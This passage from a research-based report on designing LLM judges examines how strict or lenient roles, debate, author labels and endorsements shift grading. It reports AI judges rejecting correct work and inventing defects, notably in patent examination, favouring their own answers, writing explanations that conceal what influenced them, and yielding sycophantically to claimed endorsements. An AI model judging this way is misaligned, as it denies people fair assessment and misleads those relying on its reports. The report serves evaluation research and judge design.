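The studies by Overton, Laddha and colleagues, and Song and colleagues all used small or older judges. The closest test on 2026 frontier models, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), tested detailed rules without a strict character. Ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, were given the correct answers and marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions.

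The shortest prompt contained only a minimal instruction. The longest called the model "an evaluator of response correctness", without mentioning harshness, and added principles, steps and 14 worked examples. Some principles were strict, such as marking the whole response false for one critical error or one missing part of a multi-part answer. Others protected good answers, such as a rule to accept equivalent forms of the same expression.

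Lengthening the prompt barely changed the judges' accuracy, but it shifted their errors from wrong acceptances toward wrong rejections. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors that were wrong acceptances. This share fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and it fell for nine of the ten models. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, or about 21 errors in 600 answers. If both prompts produced that many errors, the short prompt led to about 17 wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections, and the long one to about 11 and 10. The long prompt would then have replaced six wrong acceptances with six wrong rejections, which looks like a higher threshold for accepting answers, with little or no improvement in telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

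The longest prompt also changed the task slightly by requiring judges to check that the reasoning behind a matching answer was sound, so some of the new rejections may have been correct final answers with flawed working. Because the examples came with the rules, we can't tell which made the judges stricter.

The true labels are another weakness. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the verdict that at least 90% of their 60 judge set-ups agreed on, and they labelled the other 47 by hand. A mistake that nearly all the judges made would become the true label, so the study can't detect leniency that the models share.

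The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On the 124 answers where agreement was high but not unanimous, every error by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-OSS-120B was a wrong rejection, while every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance. Under every prompt, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong acceptances. Its leniency may be partly because another Google model had written the answers. A strict instruction that helps one of these judges could have no effect on another and make a third worse.

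Accuracy and leniency were about the same at low and medium reasoning effort. This doesn't contradict the Phi-4-mini results, because these prompts had no strict role for longer reasoning to amplify.

### Scores on a scale

When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, strictness can lower every score without changing how the answers rank. Song and colleagues' results let us separate the effect on scores from the effect on ranking.

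The researchers had six models score 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of English news articles from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The largest model with a disclosed size had 27 billion parameters. Two human raters had scored each essay, and three had scored each summary. The researchers compared a single judge with no special role (the baseline) with a judge that had the strict role.

On the essays, the strict role lowered the average score from 3.345 to 2.733. The human average was 3.486, so the baseline judge was already slightly harsher than the human graders. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures the typical distance from the human scores and weights large errors more heavily, rose from 0.644 to 0.973. The rank correlation with human scores, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, fell only from 0.504 to 0.499.

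Squaring the RMSE makes it possible to split the error into two parts:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{mean judge score} - \text{mean human score})^2 + \text{remainder}$$

The squared difference between the means is the error from scoring every answer too low or too high by the same amount. Adding a constant to every score would remove it. The remaining error comes from scoring some answers too high relative to others, which adding a constant can't fix.

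| Task and role | Mean score | Squared error | From the offset | Remainder | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, baseline | 3.345 | 0.415 | 0.020 | 0.395 | 0.504 |
| Essays, strict | 2.733 | 0.947 | 0.567 | 0.380 | 0.499 |
| Essays, lenient | 3.572 | 0.339 | 0.007 | 0.331 | 0.478 |
| Summaries, baseline | 3.935 | 0.465 | 0.122 | 0.343 | 0.458 |
| Summaries, strict | 3.672 | 0.781 | 0.376 | 0.406 | 0.447 |
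| Summaries, lenient | 4.228 | 0.248 | 0.003 | 0.245 | 0.417 |

On the essays, the strict role raised the squared error by 0.532. The part of the error due to the offset rose by 0.547, which accounts for the whole increase, and the remainder fell slightly. A developer could get nearly the same result by subtracting 0.6 from each of the baseline judge's scores.

For the summaries, by contrast, the offset accounts for about 80% of the added error, and the remainder grew from 0.343 to 0.406. The strict prompt for summaries contained rules aimed at particular faults. For instance, a generic description with no detail from the article could earn at most 2 for relevance or consistency. Rules like these lower some scores more than others, which might explain the larger remainder.

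These figures are approximate because they come from squaring averages over six models, which isn't the same as averaging the squares. If we average the models' squared errors instead, the shared offset accounts for about 90% of the added error on the essays and 61% on the summaries. Some of the rest comes from models shifting by different amounts. The conclusion about the essays holds under either calculation, but the one about the summaries is less certain.

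The effect varied by model. On the essays, GPT-4o-mini's RMSE more than doubled, from 0.518 to 1.199, while Gemma3-4B's rose only from 0.599 to 0.622. Across both tasks, the strict role raised the error in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. Rank correlation rose in five and fell in seven, and neither average change was statistically significant. The role clearly made the judges harsher, but there is no sign that it improved their ranking.

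A strict role might still help a lenient judge. The baseline judges scored below the human average on both tasks, so they had no overall leniency to correct. A strict role that lowered scores by 0.6 might shift an overgenerous judge's scores closer to human ones, but the developer would still need human labels to know how large the shift should be.

### The lenient role and the choice of baseline

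The lenient role reduced the error on both tasks, from 0.644 to 0.582 on the essays and from 0.682 to 0.498 on the summaries, but the rank correlation also fell, by 0.026 and 0.041. This can happen when a judge gives most answers similar high scores. If human scores are also high, the judge is rarely far off, but it ranks the answers less accurately. Song and colleagues likewise warn that the improvement may only reflect the high human averages.

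They also conclude that the lenient role moves scores only about a tenth as far as the strict role. That conclusion depends on measuring the shifts from the human average rather than from the baseline judge, which has no role. The published shifts for the strict role, −0.754 and −0.613, match the distance between its mean scores and the human ones. A role's effect should instead be measured as the difference between its scores and the baseline judge's.

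| | Strict role | Lenient role |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, measured from human scores | −0.75 | +0.09 |
| Essays, measured from the baseline judge | −0.61 | +0.23 |
| Summaries, measured from human scores | −0.61 | −0.06 |
| Summaries, measured from the baseline judge | −0.26 | +0.29 |

On the essays, the strict role still had a larger effect than the lenient one, but by a factor of 2.7 instead of nine. On the summaries, the lenient role moved scores slightly more than the strict one. But the baseline prompt for the summaries already called the judge "strict and consistent", which left the strict role less room to change scores than the lenient one. The essay results are a fairer comparison, but they cover only one task and one pair of prompts.

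### Pairing a strict judge with a lenient one

One way to correct for a strict judge is to pair it with a lenient one. Song and colleagues had a strict and a lenient copy of the same model score each text separately. Over four further rounds, each copy received the other's scores and reasons and could revise its own. The final score was the average of the two copies' scores.

The pair settled too low, below the average of the scores the strict and lenient judges gave when working alone. On the essays, that average was about 3.15, but the debate ended at 2.90. On the summaries, the figures were 3.95 and 3.83. This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, so the strict judge did pull the lenient one further than it moved itself. This may be because a critic can point to a specific flaw in the text, while a defender often has only a general impression of merit to offer.

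Agreement between the two copies didn't show that their scores were accurate. On the essays, the two copies of Qwen3.5-9B began a point apart and agreed almost exactly after one or two rounds, but on a score far below the human score. GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 3.08 to 2.45 during the debate. Gemma3-27B stayed close to the human average throughout, so debate doesn't always lower scores.

Two neutral copies had a much lower RMSE than the strict–lenient pair, at 0.733 versus 0.935 on the essays and 0.687 versus 0.813 on the summaries. Song and colleagues therefore blame the roles more than the discussion. The RMSE results fit this explanation, but the ranking results are more mixed. On the essays, rank correlation fell from 0.504 for the single judge to 0.451 with two neutral copies and 0.424 with the strict–lenient pair, so about two-thirds of the loss occurred without opposing roles.

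Hiding the other copy's numbers raised the RMSE to 1.040 and 0.994. Using different models for the two roles didn't solve the problem either. The RMSE on the essays was 0.746 with Gemma3-27B as the strict judge and Qwen3.5-9B as the lenient one, and 1.143 with the roles swapped. Gemma3-27B alone, with no role, had an RMSE of 0.528, better than any mixed pair.

Laddha and colleagues also found that debate lowered accuracy on right-or-wrong verdicts, although their debaters had no strict or lenient roles. Anyone who wants both views can average two independent scores, which takes less computation than a debate and avoids the further drop in scores.

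### Judges that fault good work

A judge can be too strict even without instructions to be harsh. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked whether each program met the written requirement. The models often rejected correct programs.

The researchers compared three prompts. One asked only for yes or no, another also asked for a short explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The more demanding prompts led to more misjudgments. The fullest prompt asked for the verdict first, so the judge gave it before writing down any objections. The request itself may have led the judge to look for faults, since only a "no" called for further work. Many developers ask for explanations hoping for more careful verdicts, and this result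 is a reason to test whether they get them.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longer prompts also made judges stricter, but with almost no loss of accuracy. The results may differ because the judges made different errors to begin with. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges mostly erred by accepting bad answers, so a drop in wrong acceptances could offset a rise in wrong rejections. Jin and Chen's judges were already rejecting good code, so making them stricter could help less.

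In another example, *PatRe* (2026) tested models on the official letters in which examiners allow or reject patent applications. The models rejected a very large share of the applications that deserved to be allowed, inventing defects to justify the decision. They seemed to assume that a rigorous examination ends in rejection. The rate of invented violations was 60.0% for the rule that a patent must define its invention clearly and 47.6% for the rule against obvious inventions.

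To find out why judges reject good work, Chen and colleagues classified the reasons behind 934 wrong rejections in their restaurant study. When the customer reviews did not name the restaurant, the judge complained in about 60% of the wrong rejections that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. The complaint was valid, and it disappeared once the reviews included the names, without any change to the judge's tone.

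Some of the remaining wrong rejections came from treating "not proven" as "wrong". The judge rejected a good recommendation because no review confirmed one of the criteria. Strict prompts can encourage this. In their strict prompt for summaries, Song and colleagues told the judge to assume flaws and "Prove otherwise", which makes a lack of evidence count against the answer. That is sensible if the answer should contain its own evidence, as a legal argument should, but it is a poor rule if the evidence was never going to be in the judge's input.

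A harsh judge also can't necessarily tell good work from bad. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, told three older models to act as rigorous reviewers for a top conference, apply its usual acceptance rate, and reject papers that were unsound, badly presented or unoriginal. The models then reviewed 400 papers, half of which the conferences had accepted.

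The two Gemini models averaged between 4.38 and 4.88 out of 10, well below the human averages of 5.42 and 5.70, while GPT-4o mini scored close to the human level. In 15 of 24 comparisons, the models' scores for accepted and rejected papers did not differ significantly. Human scores differed in every comparison, but the conferences had used those scores to make the decisions. Each comparison also had only 25 accepted and 25 rejected papers, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. Bonifazi and colleagues did not test a gentler prompt, so the study can't show whether the rigorous role helped or hurt. It does show that model judges can score more harshly than people and still separate good papers from bad ones poorly.

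Results for the AI Scientist's reviewer are better, though they don't isolate the effect of its prompt either. Rejecting every paper would have been right 59% of the time on the 500 conference submissions used in the 2024 test, so plain accuracy would be a poor measure. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that a later version of the reviewer matched or exceeded the consistency of human reviewers on balanced accuracy and other measures, even for papers published after the model's training data ended. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, the reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts that the system had written. The reviewer may have been careful and the papers all weak, or it may reject too much.

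### When the judge's feedback is used to improve answers

Developers also use a judge's comments to improve the model that writes the answers. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a harsh judge was poorly suited to this. They used an automatic method to rewrite the prompt for a model answering open-ended questions from Swiss law exams. In each of six rounds, the method revised the prompt to address weaknesses in answers that had scored worse than before.

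Qwen3-32B, which tends to score leniently, and DeepSeek-V3, which is stricter, graded answers using the same prompt. Across four answering models, prompts developed with Qwen3-32B as the judge raised the scores it gave by 4.2 to 6.7 points out of 100, and those developed with DeepSeek-V3 raised the scores it gave by 2.8 to 6.0 points.

The lenient judge's prompts also transferred better. When the strict judge scored the answers, prompts developed with the lenient judge beat the strict judge's own prompts for three of the four answering models. For Qwen3-235B, the lenient judge's prompts scored 68.7 and the strict judge's scored 62.6. When the lenient judge scored the answers, its own prompts did better for all four models.

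The wording of the prompts suggests a reason. The strict judge's feedback led to narrow prohibitions, for example against procedural tangents or particular articles of the criminal code, while the lenient judge's led to general structures for a legal answer, such as identifying the type of question before choosing a format. Those structures would be useful on new questions.

The study compared two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, that differ in size, training and probably legal knowledge, so the difference in results may come from something other than strictness. The gains were also measured by judges' scores, and the researchers checked the quality of the legal reasoning on only ten questions, chosen because their scores had risen the most. A better test would give one model the strict and lenient roles in turn and have lawyers grade the resulting answers. Until someone runs that test,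 a developer who needs a strict judge to decide which answers pass has no good reason to assume that it will also give the most useful feedback.

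## Hiding who wrote the answer

A judge can find out who wrote an answer from an authorship label in the prompt, such as a model's name or the words "your own". It may also recognise the author from the answer's style. Blinding means removing authorship labels from the prompt, which leaves the style unchanged.

The main worry is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers it wrote itself. Developers often have a model check its own work, and a judge with this tendency would grade that work leniently. A label naming the author may also affect the grade when the judge did not write the answer. The programming-feedback prompt, for example, attributed every comment to a teaching assistant.

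### "Your own" and "another model's"

Labels are hard to test on ordinary text because the style may reveal the true author regardless of the label. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having judges score choices rather than written text. They asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to pick the 20 most useful constraints for a single story from a pool of 200. Each constraint was one sentence describing an event, a style, a character or a setting. Each model did the task 30 times, producing 300 sets. Every set used the same ready-made sentences, so none carried the selecting model's writing style. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

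The first experiment used no labels. Each of the ten models rated all 300 sets three times on a scale of 1 to 7 for four criteria: originality, coherence, how much the constraints depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven models rated their own sets higher on average than other models' sets. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated their own sets clearly lower, by 0.67 and 0.90 points.

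These gaps could reflect quality instead of bias. Kimi's sets, for instance, also scored near the top with almost every other judge. To separate the two, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + \text{judge} + \text{selector} + \text{set}$$

Here "self" is 1 if the judge made the set and 0 if another model did. The judge term accounts for how severe each judge is, the selector term for how good each model's sets generally are, and the set term for the quality of the particular set. The coefficient $\beta_S$ is then the number of extra points judges give their own sets.

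With all ten judges, $\beta_S$ was 0.18. But two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between sets and placed at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every criterion. Such a judge can look biased in this regression without favouring its own sets, because if those sets are weak, other judges will score them lower while it gives them the same score as everything else. Without these two judges, $\beta_S$ was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

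Chae and colleagues also ran the analysis with all ten judges and let the size of the effect vary from judge to judge. The average stayed at 0.18, but its confidence interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, and the effect differed widely between judges. The blind experiment is therefore good evidence against a self-preference that all judges share, but it doesn't rule out self-preference in a particular judge.

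In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues added labels. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own sets with 40 sets by other models that it had scored about the same when blind. The judge then scored every set twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The average scores varied with the label, not the true source.

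| Who made the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The regression for this experiment was:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L \cdot \text{label} + \beta_A \cdot \text{actual} + \beta_{LA} \cdot (\text{label} \times \text{actual}) + \text{judge} + \text{set}$$

Labelling a set as the judge's own added 0.43 points ($\beta_L$), while actually being the judge's own added 0.02 ($\beta_A$). The label had about the same effect whether it was true or false ($\beta_{LA}$ was −0.01). Neither $\beta_A$ nor $\beta_{LA}$ differed significantly from zero. The matching was meant to bring $\beta_A$ close to zero, so its small size confirms that the pairs were well matched but is not new evidence about self-preference.

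Six of the ten judges scored sets labelled as their own higher than they did blind, and sets labelled as another model's lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the "another language model" label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them for both. Averaged over all ten, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the other label subtracted about 0.28, so roughly two-thirds of the gap came from harsher scoring of work attributed to another model. Removing that label would make most of these judges slightly more lenient, so blinding is not a way to make a judge strict.

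Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment on research proposals, after a separate model had reworded them all to even out the style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. Neither task had right answers, so the results can't show whether a label makes a judge accept more bad answers. They also cover only explicit labels. Experiments in which an answer's place in the conversation implies who wrote it seem at first to conflict with them.

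### Named authors and reputation

The labels in that experiment did not name a model. If a text is labelled "Claude", only a Claude judge can favour it as its own work, but any judge can give it a higher score if Claude has a good reputation.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested how brand names affect the judgments of three models from 2024 and 2025, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. Each then chose the best of the three posts on a title, with no labels, with true labels and with two arrangements of false labels. The table shows how often two of the models chose their own post.

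| Judge | No label | Own post labelled "Claude" | Own post labelled "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 51.4% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% |

Gemini chose its own posts far less often when they carried its own name and slightly more often when they carried a rival's. Saraf and colleagues write at one point that judges favoured text they took to be their own, but the figures for Gemini show the opposite. The labels on all three posts changed together, so the figures combine the effect of the label on the judge's own post with the effects of the labels on its rivals' posts.

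Claude's apparent self-preference also looks more like reputation. True labels raised the share of its own posts that it chose by 13.3 percentage points, but they raised ChatGPT's choice of Claude's posts by 11 points. A comparison of this kind can separate the two effects:

$$\text{self-favouring} = \text{effect of the judge's name on that judge} - \text{effect of the same name on other judges}$$

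When ChatGPT is the comparison, only about two points remain for Claude, far too few to be meaningful in a test with ten titles.

Author labels changed the choice of best post by up to 50 percentage points but moved ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12. This makes sense because a small change in the scores of two good posts can change which one wins. A developer who uses pairwise comparison therefore has more reason to hide names than one who uses scores.

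Many models also favour text labelled as human-written. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles. Thirteen models then chose the version that better matched the intended style. They picked GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time with no labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with the labels reversed. The 34.3-point gap between true and reversed labels was two and a half times the 13.7-point gap among 556 people who did the same task.

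The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had much the same effect, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the result. If the judges class themselves as AI, self-favouring would have produced the opposite result. Telling a judge that an answer came from a machine may be enough to make its grading harsher.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six older judge models on pairwise comparisons. The judges most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, followed by an ordinary person's, a language model's, and those of unknown origin. The researchers swapped the labels between the two answers and measured how much the judge's choices changed. On factual questions, swapping the human, model and unknown labels changed GPT-4o's choices by only about 6 points, but swapping labels that dated the answers to 1950 or 2025 changed them by 30.

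The judges' explanations often gave no sign of this. At most about 2% of them referred to authorship, and GPT-4o's never mentioned the date. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but in 5% or fewer on creative writing, where it still affected their choices. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to find out whether a label affected it.

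Labels had little effect on models' ratings in a task with firmer standards. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), people and three models rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. The comments were either unlabelled or labelled as written by a human, an AI or a mixture of the two. People rated fallacious comments 2.40 out of 5 without a label and 3.35 when they were labelled as human-written. The labels had a slight overall effect on the ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The labels also didn't change how well the models separated sound comments from fallacious ones.

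Several things could explain the difference. Logic leaves less room for taste than literary style does, the models rated one comment at a time instead of choosing between two, and two of the three models were newer than those in the other studies of named authors. The result is encouraging for using models to judge whether answers are right, but it comes from a single task.

### Current models and a changed filename

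The latest models still react to labels, though on average only slightly. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing quality of four unpublished texts from 0 to 10. Popov had written all four without AI. Only the filename changed, and it named no author, one of two people, or ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model scored each combination of text and filename 152 times.

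GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts 0.09 points lower when they carried a model's name than when they carried a human name or no name. Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 points higher. On average, no judge strongly favoured its own family's name, but the effects on individual texts were much larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher and a book extract 0.56 points lower when they carried the name "Claude" than when they carried a rival's name. The average difference over the four texts was −0.10.

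An average near zero can therefore mean that a label does nothing, or that it helps some answers and hurts others. In the second case, the label could decide whether an answer near the pass mark passes. Four texts is a small sample, but Popov found a similar pattern in 90 texts written by language models. Effects that were constant across texts accounted for about 18% of the label-related variation for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 63% for the other two judges.

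The effect of the filename also varied with how the judge received the file. In a small side test on one text, the "Claude" filename raised Claude's mark from 3.56 to 4.25 when it appeared in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Claude opened an uploaded file with a tool. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so this result is only a reason to test labels in the form the real system will use.

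### Recognising the author from style

Hiding the label would not help much if judges recognised their own writing. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this by disguising answers. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave its reasoning. A judge then picked between its own answer and another model's, in both orders. Mahbub and Feng discarded picks that changed with the order.

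They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, because choosing its own answer there is clearly a mistake. In a separate conversation, they asked the judge which of the two answers it had written. Judges more often preferred the wrong answers that they identified as their own (a correlation of 0.63). This doesn't prove that recognition caused the preference, because a judge might respond to both questions by picking the answer it agrees with.

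A separate model disguised the judge's own answer by replacing two words of its reasoning with synonyms. The judges then chose the correct rival answer more often. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi-K2's rose from 28.8% to 32.2%. Thirty human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers, and the change had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so the swap probably didn't work by making the answer worse.

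Even after the improvement, both judges were still wrong roughly two-thirds of the time. The swap can also make judgments worse when the judge's own answer is right. Across all questions with one right answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which was among the judges most prone to preferring their own wrong answers.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers read as though the judge had written them. The judges became better at identifying their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often. If style were the whole cause of self-preference, it should have nearly disappeared.

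The researchers' explanation is that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with. A model that misread the passage when it answered will probably misread it again when it judges. Disguising the answer's style can't fix this, because the error comes from the judge's misreading of the passage. To hide the shared misreading, the developer would have to change what the answer says.

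Style has some effect of its own. When Mahbub and Feng attached the judge's reasoning to its rival's correct choice, and the rival's reasoning to the judge's wrong choice, the three stronger models chose the correct answer more often. Restyling code without changing what it did also helped in many cases. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 39% to 50% when the model compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-4o, but accuracy stayed at 13% when the correct programs were by Phi-3.5 Mini.

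### How large self-preference is

A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may simply be bad at judging that question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations with a control. They took questions that the judge had got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and had the judge compare that with the same rival. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

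$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

On the reading questions that Mahbub and Feng used, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 28.8%, a self-preference of 6.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B the difference was −6.5 points, so it judged its own wrong answers more harshly than other models'.

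Roytburg and colleagues reproduced the methods of four earlier studies over 37,448 comparisons and attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. The 10.4% that remained after they controlled for this uncertainty is an average that includes judges with negative values, such as GPT-4 (−17.8 on one set of news summaries). The remainder was much larger for some big models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it was 19.3 of 62.0 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 of 65.4 for Llama-3.3-70B, or about a third in each case.

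These results fit better with Mahbub and Feng's than they first appear to. In both sets of experiments, judges accept wrong answers mainly because they cannot tell that the answers are wrong. Judges' preference for their own style has a smaller effect, which replacing words with synonyms can reduce. "Uncertainty" may not be quite the right word for the main cause, since a judge can be confidently mistaken. Roytburg and colleagues also limited the control to answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and the results were consistent with their main ones. This would be expected if judges favour an error they share, whoever made it.

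Other ways of measuring self-preference give different sizes and even different directions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two separate models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They counted how often each of 20 judges picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer when neither was its own. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three had a bias close to zero. The biases ranged from −23 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

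Subtracting the baseline corrects for judges that change their pick with the order of the answers, but not for a judge that prefers the style it writes in. When neither answer is the judge's own, either can be the "given" one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. Some of the +31 points may therefore reflect a preference for a style, which would apply equally to another author who wrote the same way.

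Popov's 90 model-written texts provide the best comparison of how labels and style affect grading by current models. When no author was named, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected from its general severity and the other judges' opinions. Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 points higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. Labelling those texts with the family's true name instead of a rival's raised scores by only 0.02 points with GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.16 with Gemini 4 Argon and 0.02 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, though the increase for Claude was not statistically significant.

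For GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, hiding the name would therefore leave most of the self-preference in place. Popov's design can't distinguish recognition from shared taste, but either way the cause is in the text. No self-preference remained in the blind experiment by Chae and colleagues, whose story sets had no writing style, which suggests that style matters. The tasks and models also differed, though, so the comparison isn't a direct test.

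### What to remove

Labels that show who wrote an answer are easy to remove, and a developer has little reason to keep them. Model names, people's names and signatures are the obvious ones, but filenames, dates, job titles and headings such as "AI-generated draft" can carry the same information. The text of an answer may also name its author, as when a chat model introduces itself. A neutral tag such as "Answer" should replace all of these, in the same form for every answer, because an unlabelled answer stands out among labelled ones. Judges in the tests by Marioriyad and colleagues ranked answers of "unknown" origin last.

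Removing a label can raise or lower scores. When Margalit and colleagues showed 12 models one another's names, some models' scores rose and others' fell. A developer who blinds a judge should therefore recheck its pass mark. Telling the judge instead that every answer comes from another model might make it harsher, but, like a strict role, this could raise the threshold without helping the judge find errors.

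Style, favourite phrases and invisible watermarks are much harder to remove. Rewriting every answer with a third model evens out the style, but the rewrite can add or fix errors, and then the judge is no longer grading the original. The judge should not do the rewriting, given what happened when Mahbub and Feng tried it.

A simpler remedy is to use a judge that didn't write the answer, preferably from a different model family. Margalit and colleagues found that models' accuracy on a set of factual questions correlated much more strongly with the scores other models gave them (0.90) than with the scores they gave themselves (0.54). If the same model must write and judge, changing how it judges may help. Yang, Hu and colleagues had strongly biased judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria and take the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Their original method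 scored each answer separately, so the direct comparison may have contributed to the gain as well as the separate criteria.

### The swapped-label test

A developer can find out whether labels affect a particular judge by having it grade each answer in the test set under different labels, in separate conversations. The judge sees each answer with no label, labeled as its own work, labeled as another model's, and with any name that the real system would show. Since every answer receives every label, differences in quality between authors cancel out.

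For right-or-wrong verdicts, the developer then compares TPR and TNR under each label. If "another language model" raises TNR and lowers TPR, the label has probably moved the grader's threshold. For pairwise comparisons, the developer swaps the two answers' labels, keeps their order the same, and counts how many more picks change than usually change between two unlabelled runs.

Popov's results show that labels can raise the scores of some texts and lower those of others, so judging 100 answers a few times each will reveal more than judging four answers 150 times each. It also helps to look at how much individual scores move, not only at the average. The label should reach the judge the same way it does in the real system, whether in the prompt, in a filename or through a tool.

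Swapping labels can't detect a preference that comes from the text. To detect one, the developer can use Roytburg and colleagues' control, which compares the judge's TNR on its own bad answers with its TNR on other models' bad answers to the same questions, all without author labels. If the rates are equally low, the judge is missing errors no matter who makes them, and neither blinding nor a different author will help. If the rate is clearly lower on its own answers, the developer has reason to give those answers to a different judge.

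## Hiding who endorses the answer

An endorsement cue is a statement in the prompt that someone approves or disapproves of the answer. One sentence can contain both an endorsement cue and an authorship label, as in "I wrote this and I'm happy with it".

Endorsements reach judges in several ways. People who ask for a grade often mention what they think of the text. Software that revises an answer over several rounds may leave the last round's score in the prompt. The prompt may include a note that most users preferred the answer, or the answer itself may contain a claim that an expert has checked it. Users can also dispute a verdict later in the conversation. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that models give in more easily to this kind of challenge than when they see both arguments side by side.

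### The user's opinion

The early experiments measured feedback rather than grades. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five chat assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. Some requests added that the user liked or disliked the text, or that the user had or had not written it. The comments became more positive when the user liked the text or claimed to have written it, and more negative when the user disliked it or denied writing it. Those assistants are now obsolete, and more positive comments don't prove that a judge would pass more bad answers.

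Newer experiments suggest that the user's opinion is one of the weaker endorsements. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that supported a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the claim came from an expert or a textbook than from the user. When the user and a professor backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the professor. An unsupported claim from the user still had more effect than one from an unnamed acquaintance.

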